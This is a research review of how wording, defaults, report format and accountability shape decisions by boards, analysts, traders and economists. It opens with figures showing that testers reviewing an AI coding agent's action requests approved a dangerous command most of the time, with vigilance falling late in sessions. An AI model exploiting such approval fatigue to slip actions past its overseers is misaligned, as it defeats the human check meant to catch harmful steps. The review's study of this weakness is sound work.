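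Programmers approve AI requests far more readily than doctors accept drug alerts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding assistant approved 97 percent of its requests to take individual actions, such as running a command, but rejected 39 percent of its plans. A plan is more like a strategy memo than a single action is, but many of these rejections may have been requests for changes, since users can easily send a plan back for a small revision.

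Most of the requests were probably safe, so a 97 percent approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To test how carefully people review requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session that included one request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects, and those who got through 50 requests may have been fast clickers from the start. Anthropic also published these figures to support replacing most manual approvals with automated checks, which gave it an interest in showing that people review badly.

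### What predicts acceptance

A stream of requests seems to push people toward whichever answer lets them get on with their work. For a doctor facing an alert, that usually means overriding it, while for a programmer it means approving the command. An executive with forty items to review is like the programmer, because approving a memo finishes the item and rejecting it may mean another meeting.

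Doctors may accept a larger share of alerts when they receive fewer, more important ones. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined primary care practices that had filtered out many unimportant warnings. Doctors there accepted 40 percent of 24,849 alerts, compared with 7.8 percent at the Saudi hospital, although the two settings differed in many other ways.

The effort of overriding a recommendation matters too, but the evidence doesn't show how much. Kentucky's judges had to give a reason only when they departed from the recommendation, which may have contributed to the rise in lenient decisions. But Albright's study can't separate the effect of this small burden from the effect of being shielded from blame for a mistake.

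People also override recommendations more often when they have information of their own. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault made the system display some wrong risk scores. Call workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, presumably because they could compare it with the caller's account and the family's records. An executive may catch a bad forecast in the same way, but only if they know more about the business than the memo tells them.

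A tool's influence can also fade. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a child-protection agency whose software could display risk scores in morning meetings but not afternoon ones. The scores led teams to investigate fewer low-risk reports, but the effect was modest and weakened over time. An earlier version of Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* found that judges in Virginia also seemed to use risk scores less over time. Users may have lost trust after noticing errors, as people do in studies of algorithm aversion, or gone back to old habits.

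Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges, who show little sign of relying on them too much. This may not apply to language models, which can write a persuasive case for their recommendations. A risk score is just a number, and judges can usually consult the defendant's record themselves.

### Boards that almost always say yes

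Boards approve nearly everything that management proposes. In *What do Boards Really Do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011) read a year of minutes from each of 11 Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The boards and their committees made 1,037 decisions, and on average only 2.5 percent of a company's decisions differed even partly from what the chief executive or management proposed. On business issues the figure was 1 percent. Directors disagreed among themselves slightly more often, with 3.3 percent of votes not unanimous.

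Ministers appointed the directors of these companies, which is unusual, but Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach note that directors of large public companies have described similar behavior in interviews. Votes also reveal little of a board's influence because they come late in the process. Directors asked for more information on 8 percent of issues and took some initiative on 8.1 percent. Executives may also drop a proposal before the vote if they expect the board to oppose it.

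Boards sometimes drop their objections before the vote. At two of the companies, directors wanted large cuts to the proposed budget. One board insisted on a new budget. The other approved the original after the chief executive said that the directors' intervention came close to a vote of no confidence.

Dissent can also harm or benefit the dissenter. In China, where researchers have data on individual directors' votes, Jiang, Wan and Zhao found in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* that directors who cared more about their careers were more likely to dissent, and that dissenters later gained more seats on other boards. Yang reports in *The Economics of Independent Director Exit and Voice* that dissent over financial reporting often precedes a resignation, so a board can return to unanimity because its critic has left.

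When approval is this common, a "recommended" label can barely raise it. If a board approves 97 percent of the plans it receives, the label can add at most 3 percentage points. Choosing which plan to send the board matters far more, because the board would almost always approve either Plan A or Plan B if it received only that one.

The Israeli boards had more than one option to choose from in only about 1 percent of decisions. Some directors asked for alternatives, but they usually wanted management to say clearly which one it preferred. A "recommended" label might therefore influence a board more when it has several plans to compare, because the directors would be deciding which plan to approve rather than whether to approve the only one. A label could also have an effect before the board meets, if an AI system labels one of several plans as recommended and the chief executive presents only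 that plan. The minutes would then record a routine approval, even if the chief executive had chosen the plan because of its label.

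## How report format affects analysts and accountants

Most framing experiments with professionals used a problem only a few sentences long. Accounting researchers have used something closer to a real memo, giving trained analysts pages of financial statements to read and asking them to value the company. The researchers keep the company's finances the same and change where a number appears, how it is labeled or which items it is grouped with. Analysts should be hard to mislead this way, because part of their job is to look past how a company presents its results.

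### A gain inside the interest line

In *Earnings*, Hirst and Hopkins (2000) recruited 47 analysts and portfolio managers from investment firms. They averaged 14 years of experience as analysts, and 85 percent held the CFA charter, a demanding qualification. Each read one version of the accounts of a fictional maker of electronic test equipment and estimated what its shares were worth.

In every version, the company owned shares in other businesses, and those shares had risen in value. Under US rules, such gains didn't count toward net income until the company sold the shares. One version held its shares and reported no profit growth for three years. Another sold some each year, immediately bought similar ones and reported growth of 11 percent a year. These two versions had the same assets and debts, so they should have been worth the same. In the third version, the 11 percent growth came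 from higher sales, which are more likely to last.

| Source of profit growth | Latest net income | Average estimate of share value |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | $8.0 million | $11.25 |
| Selling shares and buying similar ones | $10.0 million | $15.78 |
| Higher sales | $10.0 million | $16.31 |

Selling and rebuying the shares raised the average estimate by 40 percent. The analysts valued this company almost as highly as the one with growing sales. The difference was 53 cents, but each group had fewer than 20 people, and the margin of error on the difference is about $2.70.

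The gain was hard to spot because the accounts combined it with interest costs. In the latest year, the company made $3.0 million before tax by selling shares and subtracted this from $11.0 million of interest costs. The income statement showed the resulting $8.0 million on a single line for net financing costs, so a one-time gain looked like cheaper borrowing. A division could do the same in a budget request by including a one-time rebate in "supply costs, net".

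The higher profit explains only part of the difference in the analysts' valuations. Earnings per share were $1.00 instead of $0.81. At the no-growth company's price-to-earnings ratio of about 14, the extra 19 cents would have added some $2.70 to the share value, but the analysts' valuations differed by $4.53. Much of the rest probably reflects expected growth, since the analysts also gave the company with the higher profit a better rating for growth prospects (8.6 against 6.4 on a 15-point scale).

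### Making the gain easier to find

A US rule soon required companies to report comprehensive income, which includes gains on shares they haven't sold. The test-equipment maker's comprehensive income was $8.9 million whether or not it had sold the shares it held. The rule let companies put this figure in a separate performance statement or in the statement of changes in equity, which analysts regarded as one of the least useful parts of the accounts. Hirst and Hopkins tested both placements on 62 more analysts and compared them with 34 analysts from the original experiment.

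| Position of comprehensive income | Company that sold shares | Company that held them | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not reported | $15.78 | $11.25 | $4.53 |
| Statement of changes in equity | $14.81 | $12.49 | $2.32 |
| Separate performance statement | $13.40 | $12.57 | $0.83 |

Format effects like these have three main explanations. Readers may give less weight to information that takes work to extract. They may treat a number's position as a sign of its importance. Or they may apply a rule they have learned for a category, such as "debt" or "cost", without checking whether the item fits it.

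The fall from $4.53 to $0.83 supports the explanation based on effort. Analysts who didn't receive the comprehensive income figure could have worked it out from the accounts, but evidently most did not. This result warrants some caution because these analysts took part in the earlier experiment, so they were not assigned to versions purely at random.

The evidence on position is weaker than it looks. The $2.32 gap was statistically significant and the $0.83 gap was not, but that doesn't establish that the two gaps differ. The difference between them is $1.49, with a margin of error of about $3.50, based on a rough calculation from the published test statistics. The University of Texas at Austin's *Hirst wins research award for paper that informed 2011 accounting standards* (2011) reports that the research nonetheless informed a US rule change that ended the option of using the equity statement.

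A larger experiment also fits the explanation based on effort. *The financial analyst forecasting literature* (Ramnath, Rock and Shane, 2008) describes a study of 113 analysts by Hopkins, Houston and Peters. The method a company used to account for a merger changed the analysts' valuations, unless the accounts clearly showed the method's effect on income.

### Bank specialists

Marlys Lipe objected that the analysts in the comprehensive income experiment were not specialists, and that share trading is a sideline for an electronics company. For a bank, gains and losses on securities are part of the core business. *Fair Values, Comprehensive Income Reporting, and Bank Analysts’ Risk and Valuation Judgments* reports an experiment with 80 analysts who specialized in banks and other financial institutions. Some read about a bank with a large exposure to interest rates, and others about a bank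 that had hedged that exposure.

Under the rules then in force, a bank's statements included gains and losses on only some of its securities, and the notes covered its other financial assets and debts. In this format, moving comprehensive income from one statement to the other made no difference to the specialists. In a 2000 study by Maines and McDaniel, which used an insurance company's accounts, nonprofessional investors noticed how much comprehensive income varied wherever it appeared, but its position affected how much weight they gave it. This is the best evidence that readers treat position as a sign of importance, because these investors had already found the number.

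Format still influenced the specialists in another way. They recognized from the information in the notes that the exposed bank was riskier, but they didn't value it any lower until its statements included gains and losses on all its financial assets and debts. The published version of the research, *Fair values, income measurement, and bank analysts' risk and valuation judgments* (Hirst, Hopkins and Wahlen, 2004), concentrates on this measurement problem.

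Specific knowledge therefore seems to protect readers from the effects of format better than years of experience do. The analysts who valued the test-equipment maker averaged 14 years in the job and missed the share sales, while bank analysts who knew which figures mattered did not depend on where those figures appeared. But these results come from separate experiments about different companies, and time may matter as much as knowledge. According to Ramnath and colleagues, analysts in the published bank study made better decisions if they followed fewer companies than the median. They may have known more about banks, or just had more time to read the notes. An executive with forty items to review lacks both the specific knowledge and the time for most of them.

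Specialist knowledge also helps people interpret grouped results. Maines, McDaniel and Harris tested 56 professional analysts and 60 MBA students on segment reports, which divide a company's results among its businesses. The analysts used the reports more effectively than the students. They also had more confidence in a report whose segments matched the ones the company used for its own decisions, so they apparently considered where the grouping came from. The managers who split budgets evenly across whichever units were listed seem to have thought less about the origin of the grouping.

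### Debt or equity

Some securities, such as preferred stock, combine features of debt and equity. Preferred stock usually pays a fixed dividend, as a loan pays interest, but it can also carry voting rights. In *The effect of financial statement classification of hybrid financial instruments*, Hopkins (1996) tested how 83 analysts responded to the category a company chose for such a security. According to Ramnath and colleagues, analysts overemphasized the security's debt features when the balance sheet classed it as a liability, and its equity features when it was classed as equity.

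Effort probably doesn't explain this, because the category was easy to see. The analysts seem to have applied what they knew about ordinary loans or ordinary shares to a security that was neither.

Later evidence is more encouraging. *How Do Experienced Users Evaluate Hybrid Financial Instruments?* (2016) found that experienced finance professionals relied mostly on a security's features, even when the company had already classified it as debt or equity. They were judging credit, though, and lenders have an obvious reason to check what a borrower must pay and when. They also disagreed about which features mattered most, so they did not all reach the same view. US rules still require companies to pick one category. Linsmeier, Partridge and Shakespeare (2020) are still studying when shareholders treat preferred stock like debt, in *Investors' Assessment of the Dilution and Solvency Effects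 of Preferred Stock Instruments*.

### Profit, loss, revenue and cost

Managers also bring learned associations to everyday accounting terms. Sullivan (1997), in *Corporate Managers' Risky Behavior*, sent investment choices to senior finance executives at small and medium-sized manufacturers in New England. The 72 who replied were mostly finance chiefs, treasurers and vice presidents of finance, and they averaged almost 22 years of corporate work.

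One choice closely resembled the $60 million memo but involved less money. A division was expected to lose $600,000, and the executives chose between a sure result and a gamble. When the text described money saved, 37 percent took the gamble, compared with 75 percent when it described money lost. The gap of 38 percentage points has a margin of error of about 21 points. It is close to the gap among members of parliament, so the standard wording still influenced these executives after two decades in corporate work.

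Sullivan then varied the kind of figure they had to consider.

| Figures in the two versions | Chose the riskier option, first version | Chose the riskier option, second version |
|---|---|---|
| Profits; losses | 21–22% | 74–76% |
| Profits; research spending | 12% | 38% |
| Revenues; costs | 22% | 38% |
| Profits; waste-disposal costs | 14% | 51% |

The comparison of revenues and costs is the cleanest test of format. One version fixed costs and let revenue vary, and the other did the reverse. In both, the safe project earned a certain profit of $325,000, while the risky one had a 70 percent chance of earning $415,000 and a 30 percent chance of $115,000. The risky project was more popular when costs varied, but the gap of 17 points has a margin of error of about 21, so it may be due to chance.

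Sullivan argues that managers think of a cost together with the revenue it will bring, so the overall result still looks like a gain and they stay cautious. Waste disposal brings in no revenue, which would explain why more managers gambled on it. This fits the idea of learned rules for categories, but waste disposal also differs from launching a product in other ways. The research choice was also flawed because the uncertain budget cost $7,500 more on average, so an executive could reject it to save money rather than to avoid risk.

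### Audit questions and charts

The wording of a question can affect how much checking accountants do. In a 1994 experiment, Craig Emby found that auditors planned more testing of a client's accounts when asked to judge the risk of its internal controls than when asked to judge their strength. A question about risk may direct attention to weaknesses rather than safeguards. An executive who asks "how solid is this forecast?" may likewise get a less thorough check than one who asks "how could this forecast be wrong?"

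Iris Vessey's 1991 theory of cognitive fit holds that charts suit questions about trends and relationships, while tables suit questions about exact amounts. A chart could quickly show that costs are rising faster than sales, but an executive who wants to know whether profit will fall below the minimum a loan requires needs the exact figure. Charts can also make changes look larger than they are. If the vertical axis starts at $90 million, a rise in sales from $95 million to $100 million doubles the height of the bar.

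### Pro forma earnings

Companies often publish their own profit figure, called pro forma earnings, alongside the one that accounting rules require. The pro forma figure typically leaves out certain costs and is often higher. Miller and Frederickson (2004), in *The Effects of Pro Forma Earnings Disclosures*, gave analysts and nonprofessional investors an earnings announcement with or without a pro forma figure. Including it raised the nonprofessionals' estimates of the share price but not the analysts'.

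The nonprofessionals converted the same earnings into a higher price because the announcement struck them as better news, not because they put the higher profit into their calculations. Analysts used well-defined valuation models, which left less room for a general impression to affect the result. Applying a fixed test to every proposal, such as a minimum return after all costs, might protect an executive in the same way.

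Elliott (2006), in *Are Investors Influenced by Pro Forma Emphasis and Reconciliations in Earnings Announcements?*, found that emphasis on the pro forma figure, rather than its mere presence, swayed nonprofessional investors. A reconciliation, which lists the differences between the two profit figures, reduced this influence. Analysts, however, considered the pro forma figure more reliable when a reconciliation came with it, and relied on it more. They may have been right to, since they could now check the figure.

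### Summaries written by software

Executives often read little of a report beyond its summary, so whoever writes the summary has considerable influence. Cardinaels, Hollander and White (2019), in *Automatic summarization of earnings releases*, compared summaries by company managers with ones by simple algorithms. The algorithms' summaries were generally less positive, often without losing relevant information. In an experiment, nonprofessional investors who received an earnings release with an algorithm's summary valued the company lower, and were more confident in their estimates, than those who received a manager's summary. The participants didn't know who or what had written the summary, according to McCombs School of Business' *To Remove Corporate Bias, Let Algorithms Summarize Earnings*, so the difference did not come from trust in computers.

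The algorithm in the experiment summarized a text by copying the sentences that most resembled the rest of it. When it summarized a 2016 release by the retailer Target, it picked a sentence reporting a 5.4 percent fall in sales. When Cardinaels and colleagues deleted words such as "pharmacy" elsewhere in the release, the algorithm no longer picked that sentence. A company that knew the method could therefore keep bad news out of the summary without removing it from the release.

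Language models write new sentences, which gives them more room to change the tone. *Bloated Disclosures* (2023) found that ChatGPT's summaries amplified the tone of company documents, whether positive or negative. The summaries also explained stock market reactions better than the full documents did, so part of the change may come from removing filler that obscured the message.

Summaries also affect what people ask about. *Enhancing Investor Engagement with AI-Summarized Disclosures* (2025) reports a field experiment in which investors on conference calls asked 46 percent more questions when they had an AI summary of the annual report, and their questions followed the summary's topics more closely. An executive who uses an AI summary to question a drafter may be less likely to ask about what the summary omits.

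AI summaries can still improve judgment. LeCompte's *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors* describes research in which readers forecast earnings more accurately from summaries suited to their expertise than from the full transcript of a conference call. The improvement was 18 percent for sophisticated investors and 7 percent for others.

Report format can also affect AI systems. In *Reading Is Not Using*, Liu and Liu (2026) gave language models the same information about a company, including a disclosed risk, and increased the amount of unrelated text from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The models could still find the risk when asked, but its influence on their investment judgments fell until it was indistinguishable from noise. The bank specialists had also recognized a risk that did not affect their valuations.

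An AI that drafts a memo from a long file could therefore list a risk correctly and still recommend a plan as if the risk did not exist. Asking it to name the risks would not reveal this. A better check is to remove the risk disclosure and see whether the judgment changes, as Liu and Liu did with real company filings.

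## Does experience reduce these effects?

The analysts who missed the electronics company's share sales had long careers, but there is still a serious argument that experience should help. Experts face the same kind of choice many times, soon find out how each choice turned out, and lose money when they choose badly. An expert who chose based on whether an option was described with "keeps" or "loses" would notice the losses and learn to ignore the wording.

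### How well the argument fits strategy decisions

Executives make strategy decisions too rarely to learn much from repetition. A dealer who makes six trades a month makes 72 a year, while an executive may face a competitor that threatens $60 million of profit two or three times in a career, and each competitor will be different. The argument that experience reduces these effects fits annual budgets better, because executives set them every year.

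Feedback is slow and hard to interpret. A plan may take three years to succeed or fail, and by then the market has changed and the executive may have left. An executive can also learn little from one result, because Plan B fails two times in three even when approving it was right. Suppose executives who ignore wording pick successful plans 60 percent of the time, and those who are swayed by it do so 50 percent of the time. A researcher would need nearly 400 decisions from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference.

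Even fast, clear feedback might not reduce the effect of wording. An executive who approves Plan A and keeps $20 million sees the forecast come true, but can't tell from that result that they would have approved Plan B if the memo had said "loses".

Executives can lose bonuses and jobs over bad decisions, but the two plans in the memo are worth the same on average, so following the wording costs no money on average. It does cost money when one plan is better, but the executive rarely learns what the rejected plan would have earned. Dorison and Heller's experiments suggest that following the wording may even bring social rewards.

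### What card dealers learn

The best evidence that experience helps comes from people who trade collectibles. In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, List (2003) studied the endowment effect, a reluctance to trade something away merely because one owns it. In the usual test, an experimenter gives each person one of two items of similar value, chosen at random, and offers to swap it for the other. If ownership made no difference, the swap rate, averaged across the two items, would be 50 percent.

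List found that behavior came closer to this standard as market experience increased. The most experienced sports-card dealers, who made six or more trades a month and had typically done so for years, showed no significant endowment effect. This may be because people who don't mind parting with things trade more, not because trading changed their behavior, but List tested for this and concluded that experience itself played a significant role. In a further experiment, reported in 2011, List assigned trading experience to people instead of comparing those who had sought it out, and experience again weakened the effect.

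It is less clear what the dealers had learned. List suggests that they had become surer of what goods were worth to them. But in a 2004 experiment, List found that heavy card traders were also more willing to swap mugs and chocolate bars, and trading cards does not teach people what a mug is worth to them. Engelmann and Hollard (2009), in *A Shock Therapy Against the "Endowment Effect"*, propose that experience removes uncertainty about trading itself. On this view, people turn down a swap because they overestimate its risks and hidden drawbacks, such as offending whoever gave them the item, so they may keep what they have without being especially averse to losing it.

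Engelmann and Hollard tested whether forcing people to trade makes them more willing to trade later, using 74 students in Martinique. In each of three rounds, every student received one of two everyday goods, such as coffee or rice, and could trade with the others. Trading was voluntary in half of the sessions. In the rest, anyone who failed to trade lost the item. Each student then received either a rewritable DVD or a pack of copy paper and, alone with the experimenter, could swap it for the other. The swap rate averaged 32 percent after voluntary trading and 46 percent after forced trading.

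This result is only suggestive, because the 14-point difference has a margin of error of about 22 points. Engelmann and Hollard report a test that is close to statistical significance (p = 0.054), but the test seems to assume that forced trading had no effect on students who received a DVD. Participants may also have taken forced trading as a hint that the experimenters wanted them to trade, as Engelmann and Hollard acknowledge.

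Their explanation for why people learn slowly from markets is still useful. People who are free to choose avoid the trades that would show them that trading is safe. In the voluntary sessions, three of the ten students who had traded two or three times accepted the final swap, and so did three of the ten who had never traded. Likewise, an executive who always lets "Plan A proceeds unless you object" go ahead would get no practice at objecting, even over twenty years, and would never find out how much trouble an objection would cause.

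### Traders who reacted more strongly than students

Choosing between Plan A and Plan B involves risk, unlike swapping a mug for a chocolate bar. People who work on the trading floor of the Chicago Board of Trade take or handle risks all day, see results quickly and can lose real money. If experience reduces these effects in risky choices, they should be among the hardest people to influence.

In *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?*, Haigh and List (2002) expected experience to reduce these effects. Myopic loss aversion is loss aversion combined with a habit of judging results over short periods. Economists have used it to explain why investors demand much higher returns from shares than from bonds, since shares often fall from month to month even when they do well over decades.

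In each of the experiment's nine rounds, participants could bet up to 100 units of money. They had a one-third chance of winning two and a half times their stake and a two-thirds chance of losing it, so each unit staked earned an average of 1/3 × 2.5 − 2/3 × 1 ≈ 0.17. One group chose a stake and saw the result every round, while the other chose one stake for three rounds at a time and saw only the combined result.

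Grouping the rounds makes losses rarer. A single bet loses two times in three, but three equal bets together lose money only if all of them fail, which happens about 30 percent of the time (8 in 27). Someone who counts each dollar lost as heavily as δ dollars gained should accept a single bet if δ is below 1.25 and a block of three if δ is below 1.56. A person with a δ of 1.4 would therefore reject the bets one at a time but accept them in threes.

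Haigh and List recruited 54 people from the Chicago floor, including some clerks and exchange staff, and 64 students from the University of Maryland. They made each unit worth four times as much to the traders, to allow for their higher pay.

| Participants | Average stake, results every round | Average stake, results every three rounds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 50.9 | 62.5 | 11.6 |
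| Traders | 45.6 | 74.3 | 28.7 |

The traders responded to the grouping, apparently more than the students did. They responded again when betting their own winnings, staking 39 percent of them with frequent results and 60 percent with infrequent ones. It is less certain that they were more susceptible than students. The effect in the table is 17 points larger for traders, but a rough calculation from the published figures puts the margin of error on that gap between 12 and 21 points, depending on how consistently each person bet. Haigh and List's own analysis, which allowed for repeated bets by the same person, did support a larger effect among traders. Either way, the experiment provides no sign that working on a trading floor reduced the effect.

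Coval and Shumway (2005), in *Do Behavioral Biases Affect Prices?*, also found strong loss aversion among Chicago Board of Trade traders, this time in their actual trading. Haigh and List suggest that risky choices may involve different mental processes from riskless swaps, which would explain why card dealers improve and floor traders don't. Alternatively, trading floors may train people to react to every loss, so that practice strengthens loss aversion.

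### Currency traders who saw fewer prices

In Haigh and List's experiment, people who saw results less often also had to commit to their stakes for longer, so two things changed at once. Larson, List and Metcalfe (2016), in *Can Myopic Loss Aversion Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?*, avoided this problem in a field experiment. They invited professional currency traders to try a new trading platform for two weeks, without telling them that it was part of a study. Traders could buy and sell a fund linked to the US dollar whenever they liked. One group saw the fund's price every second and the other every four hours.

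The analysis covered 151 traders. Over the last two days, those who saw prices less often kept 36.4 percent of their portfolio in the fund, compared with 27.4 percent for the others. There was no clear difference in the first week, which makes sense because traders first had to learn that the fund tended to rise. Price frequency affected traders with more years of market experience about as much as those with fewer.

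Traders who saw fewer prices also earned 53 percent more on average, but this figure should be read with caution. Larson and colleagues had designed the fund to rise, and an exceptional week pushed its average return to 236 percent, so holding more of it was bound to pay. In both groups, the average profit exceeded the 90th-percentile profit because a few very large winners pulled the average up. Larson and colleagues also left out people who never traded. If constant price changes discouraged some people from trading, the remaining groups were not strictly comparable.

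Executives similarly choose how often to review results. A new business that should make money over three years may lose money in many individual months, so a board that receives monthly results will see more losses than one that receives annual results. Monthly reports can also help a board catch a real problem early. The currency traders had less reason to worry about missing one because their fund was designed to rise in value.

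### Economists at two conferences

Professional economists might seem especially hard to influence, since many of them teach the theory that wording and defaults shouldn't matter. In *Are Experimental Economists Prone to Framing Effects?*, Gächter, Orzen and colleagues (2007) tested 120 people, mostly experimental economists, who had submitted papers to a conference in Nottingham. Registering late cost $50 more. A random half received an email that described this as a discount for registering early, and the other half received one that described it as a penalty for registering late. None of them knew the email was an experiment.

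| Participants | Registered early, "discount" | Registered early, "penalty" |
|---|---|---|
| PhD students | 67% of 18 | 93% of 27 |
| Faculty | 88% of 43 | 81% of 32 |

The word "penalty" seems to have led more students, but not more faculty, to register early. The student result rests on small numbers, though, since only eight registered late, six of them in the discount group. The faculty result has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, so it doesn't rule out a modest effect.

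Gächter and colleagues connect their result to evidence that experienced people are less prone to such effects, but faculty have also registered for more conferences than students, they earn more, and their universities may be paying the fee. Knowledge of the research probably doesn't explain the difference, because the students were specializing in experimental economics too. The $50 also involved no gamble, so the study tested goal framing, not a choice like the one between Plan A and Plan B.

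Löfgren, Martinsson and colleagues (2011), in *Are experienced people affected by a pre-set default option*, tested a default on environmental economists registering for a conference in Gothenburg. The form asked whether they wanted to pay to offset the carbon emissions from their flight, at €10 from within Europe and €40 from elsewhere. The form had "yes" already selected for some people and "no" for others, while the rest had to choose with neither selected. Among the 240 people in the analysis, 43.2 percent of those with "yes" as the default paid, compared with 39.3 percent of those with "no" and 46.8 percent of those with no default.

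None of these differences was statistically significant. With roughly 80 people in each group, the 4-point gap between the two defaults has a margin of error of about 15 points. An effect as large as the 27-point average in Jachimowicz and colleagues' meta-analysis is therefore unlikely, but an 11-point effect, as in the organ-donation replication, would fit the data.

Löfgren and colleagues conclude that experience weakens defaults, but they had no inexperienced group for comparison. *Air passenger willingness to pay for carbon offsets*, a study presented in 2025, found a significant default effect in an experiment with real money and flights, but it differed in too many ways to serve as that comparison. The economists in Löfgren's study may also have resisted the default because they held firm opinions about offsets, which people can have without expertise. Being a professor made no clear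 difference to whether they paid for offsets.

### Which kind of experience an executive has

Suppose a hotel group hires a chief executive who has spent 30 years at an airline and has seniority but little knowledge of hotels. This person has practice approving aircraft purchases, with some chance to see how those turned out, but none choosing hotel sites. The board may also have picked someone who already looked past the wording of proposals, which would be a selection effect that requires no learning.

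These differences matter because the evidence for each kind of experience is uneven. Beyond the conference fee result, there is little evidence that seniority reduces these effects. Domain knowledge may have helped the bank analysts who ignored where a figure appeared, and it could explain the carbon-offset result. Practice helped with swaps but apparently not with bets. As for selection, members of parliament responded to gain and loss wording about as much as citizens did, or more, although voters don't choose politicians for answering consistently under both wordings.

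| Type of experience | Best comparison | Closest evidence on executives |
|---|---|---|
| Practice at riskless trades | Smaller endowment effect among List's most active dealers | No known study |
| Practice at risky bets | Effect at least as large among Haigh and List's traders as among students | No known study |
| Years in the job | No clear difference among Larson and colleagues' currency traders | Sullivan's long-serving finance executives responded to wording |
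| Seniority | Wording affected PhD students but not clearly faculty in Gächter and colleagues' test | No known study comparing ranks |
| Domain knowledge | No clear default effect among Löfgren and colleagues' economists, but no comparison group | No known study |
| Selection into the job | Politicians and citizens responded about equally to wording | No known study |

The senior executives in McKinsey's budget game probably had practice at setting real budgets, yet last year's figures still influenced them. The game included no novices for comparison, so nobody can tell whether that practice reduced the effect. A direct test would randomly assign executives different wordings of a memo, then compare the effect of wording on those who had made many similar decisions with its effect on those who had made few. The two groups might differ in other ways, so the strongest test would also randomly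 assign who gets practice, as List did with trading.

Executives get plenty of practice at approving documents, but this may make them less careful. Anthropic's paid testers were less likely to reject a dangerous command late in a session than early on. If most memos are sound and the problems with the occasional bad one take years to appear, an executive may learn that reading closely is rarely worth the time.

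## When having to justify a decision helps and when it hurts

An executive who expects questions from the board has a reason to read a memo closely, even if most memos are sound. Psychologists use the term "accountability" for the belief that one may have to justify a decision to somebody else. In experiments, accountability has weakened some biases and strengthened others, so it may not stop an executive from being swayed by words like "keeps" or "loses".

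### Kinds of accountability

Suppose an executive choosing between Plan A and Plan B must explain the choice at next month's board meeting. If the chair has already praised Plan A, the easiest choice is to approve it without much thought. If the executive doesn't know what the directors think, it makes sense to prepare for objections to either plan. This preparation is called pre-emptive self-criticism (Vieider, 2008, *Separating Real Incentives and Accountability*).

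The effect of having to justify a decision also depends on when the executive hears about the meeting. An executive who hears about it before opening the memo can still weigh both plans, but after signing, they already have a decision to defend.

People may have to justify how they made a decision (process accountability) or be judged by how it turned out (outcome accountability). Plan B usually fails, so a board that looks only at results would blame the executive for most good decisions to approve it. But process accountability can also lead to mistakes. In *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017) had people learn how well several clues predicted an outcome. Process accountability encouraged them to stick too closely to the rules, while outcome accountability encouraged them to stray too far.

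*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of this research, concluded that accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people learn of it before they form an opinion and don't know their audience's views. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about the process more than the result. Few real approvals meet all these conditions, since executives often know what the chief executive wants and investors mostly ask about results.

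Careful thinking also corrects only some errors. According to Vieider's summary, accountability reduces bias when people know the right answer or can find it with more effort. Simonson and Nye (1992), for example, found that accountable people were less likely to continue with something just because they had already spent money on it. Their participants were business students, many of whom had probably learned in class to ignore such costs. When no answer is clearly right, people tend to pick the option that is easiest to justify. Neither Plan A nor Plan B is clearly right, so an accountable executive may look for the one that is easier to justify.

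### Giving reasons after reading one wording

The simplest way to make people justify a choice is to ask for their reasons. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, tested this on 365 Princeton students with seven problems, including the disease problem and a choice between cancer treatments. Each student saw only one wording of any given problem. Half had to write a brief rationale for every choice, and the others just chose.

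The wording affected answers to all seven problems. In the disease problem, 28 percent took the gamble under gain wording and 68 percent under loss wording. Asking for reasons did not clearly reduce the effect in any problem. It seemed to increase the effect in the cancer problem, where the wording significantly affected only students who gave reasons, but one such result among so many tests could easily be chance.

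About 234 students answered the disease problem, too few to rule out that giving reasons halved the 40-point gap. The consistent results across seven problems are more persuasive than the result from any one. Still, writing a line or two on a questionnaire is a mild form of accountability, since nobody was going to question the students about their reasons.

The earlier experiments that LeBoeuf and Shafir review gave mixed results. Miller and Fagley (1991) found a significant framing effect only when they did not ask for a rationale, and even then several well-known framing effects did not appear. In a 1994 study, Takemura found no framing effect among people who gave reasons. In Takemura's 1993 study, 54 percent of those who gave reasons took the gamble under gain wording and 81 percent under loss wording. Takemura did not count this as a framing effect because most people preferred the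 gamble either way. LeBoeuf and Shafir do, and they are right to, since the share who took the gamble was still 27 percentage points higher under loss wording.

Sieck and Yates (1997) found that justification reduced framing in the disease problem, but only when participants had to think about the problem for 50 minutes before choosing, and an 18-point gap between the frames still remained. The delay could also have weakened the framing effect by letting people forget the original wording. An executive with ten minutes for a memo is unlikely to benefit from either long thought or forgetting.

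### Giving reasons after reading both wordings

People who think harder seem to choose more consistently once they have seen both wordings. LeBoeuf and Shafir gave another 292 students both versions of the disease problem, about 50 minutes apart, and measured how much they enjoyed effortful thinking. Among those who enjoyed it more, 79 percent made the same choice both times, compared with 65 percent of the others. But the wording had influenced the two groups' first answers about equally. The more thoughtful students were better at noticing a possible contradiction, and they may have just repeated a first answer that the wording had shaped.

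Vieider's experiment presented the two wordings on the same page. In the gain version, 166 students in Rotterdam imagined or received €20 and chose between another €5 for certain and a 25 percent chance of another €20. In the loss version, they started with €40 and chose between giving up €15 and a 75 percent chance of losing €20. Both versions offered a total of €25 for certain or a gamble that paid €40 a quarter of the time and €20 otherwise.

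Some students knew in advance that an experimenter would interview them about their choices, while the others answered anonymously. In each group, some had a chance of being paid according to their choices.

| | Hypothetical money | Real money |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous: changed their choice with the wording | 56% | 52% |
| Interviewed: changed their choice with the wording | 40% | 37% |

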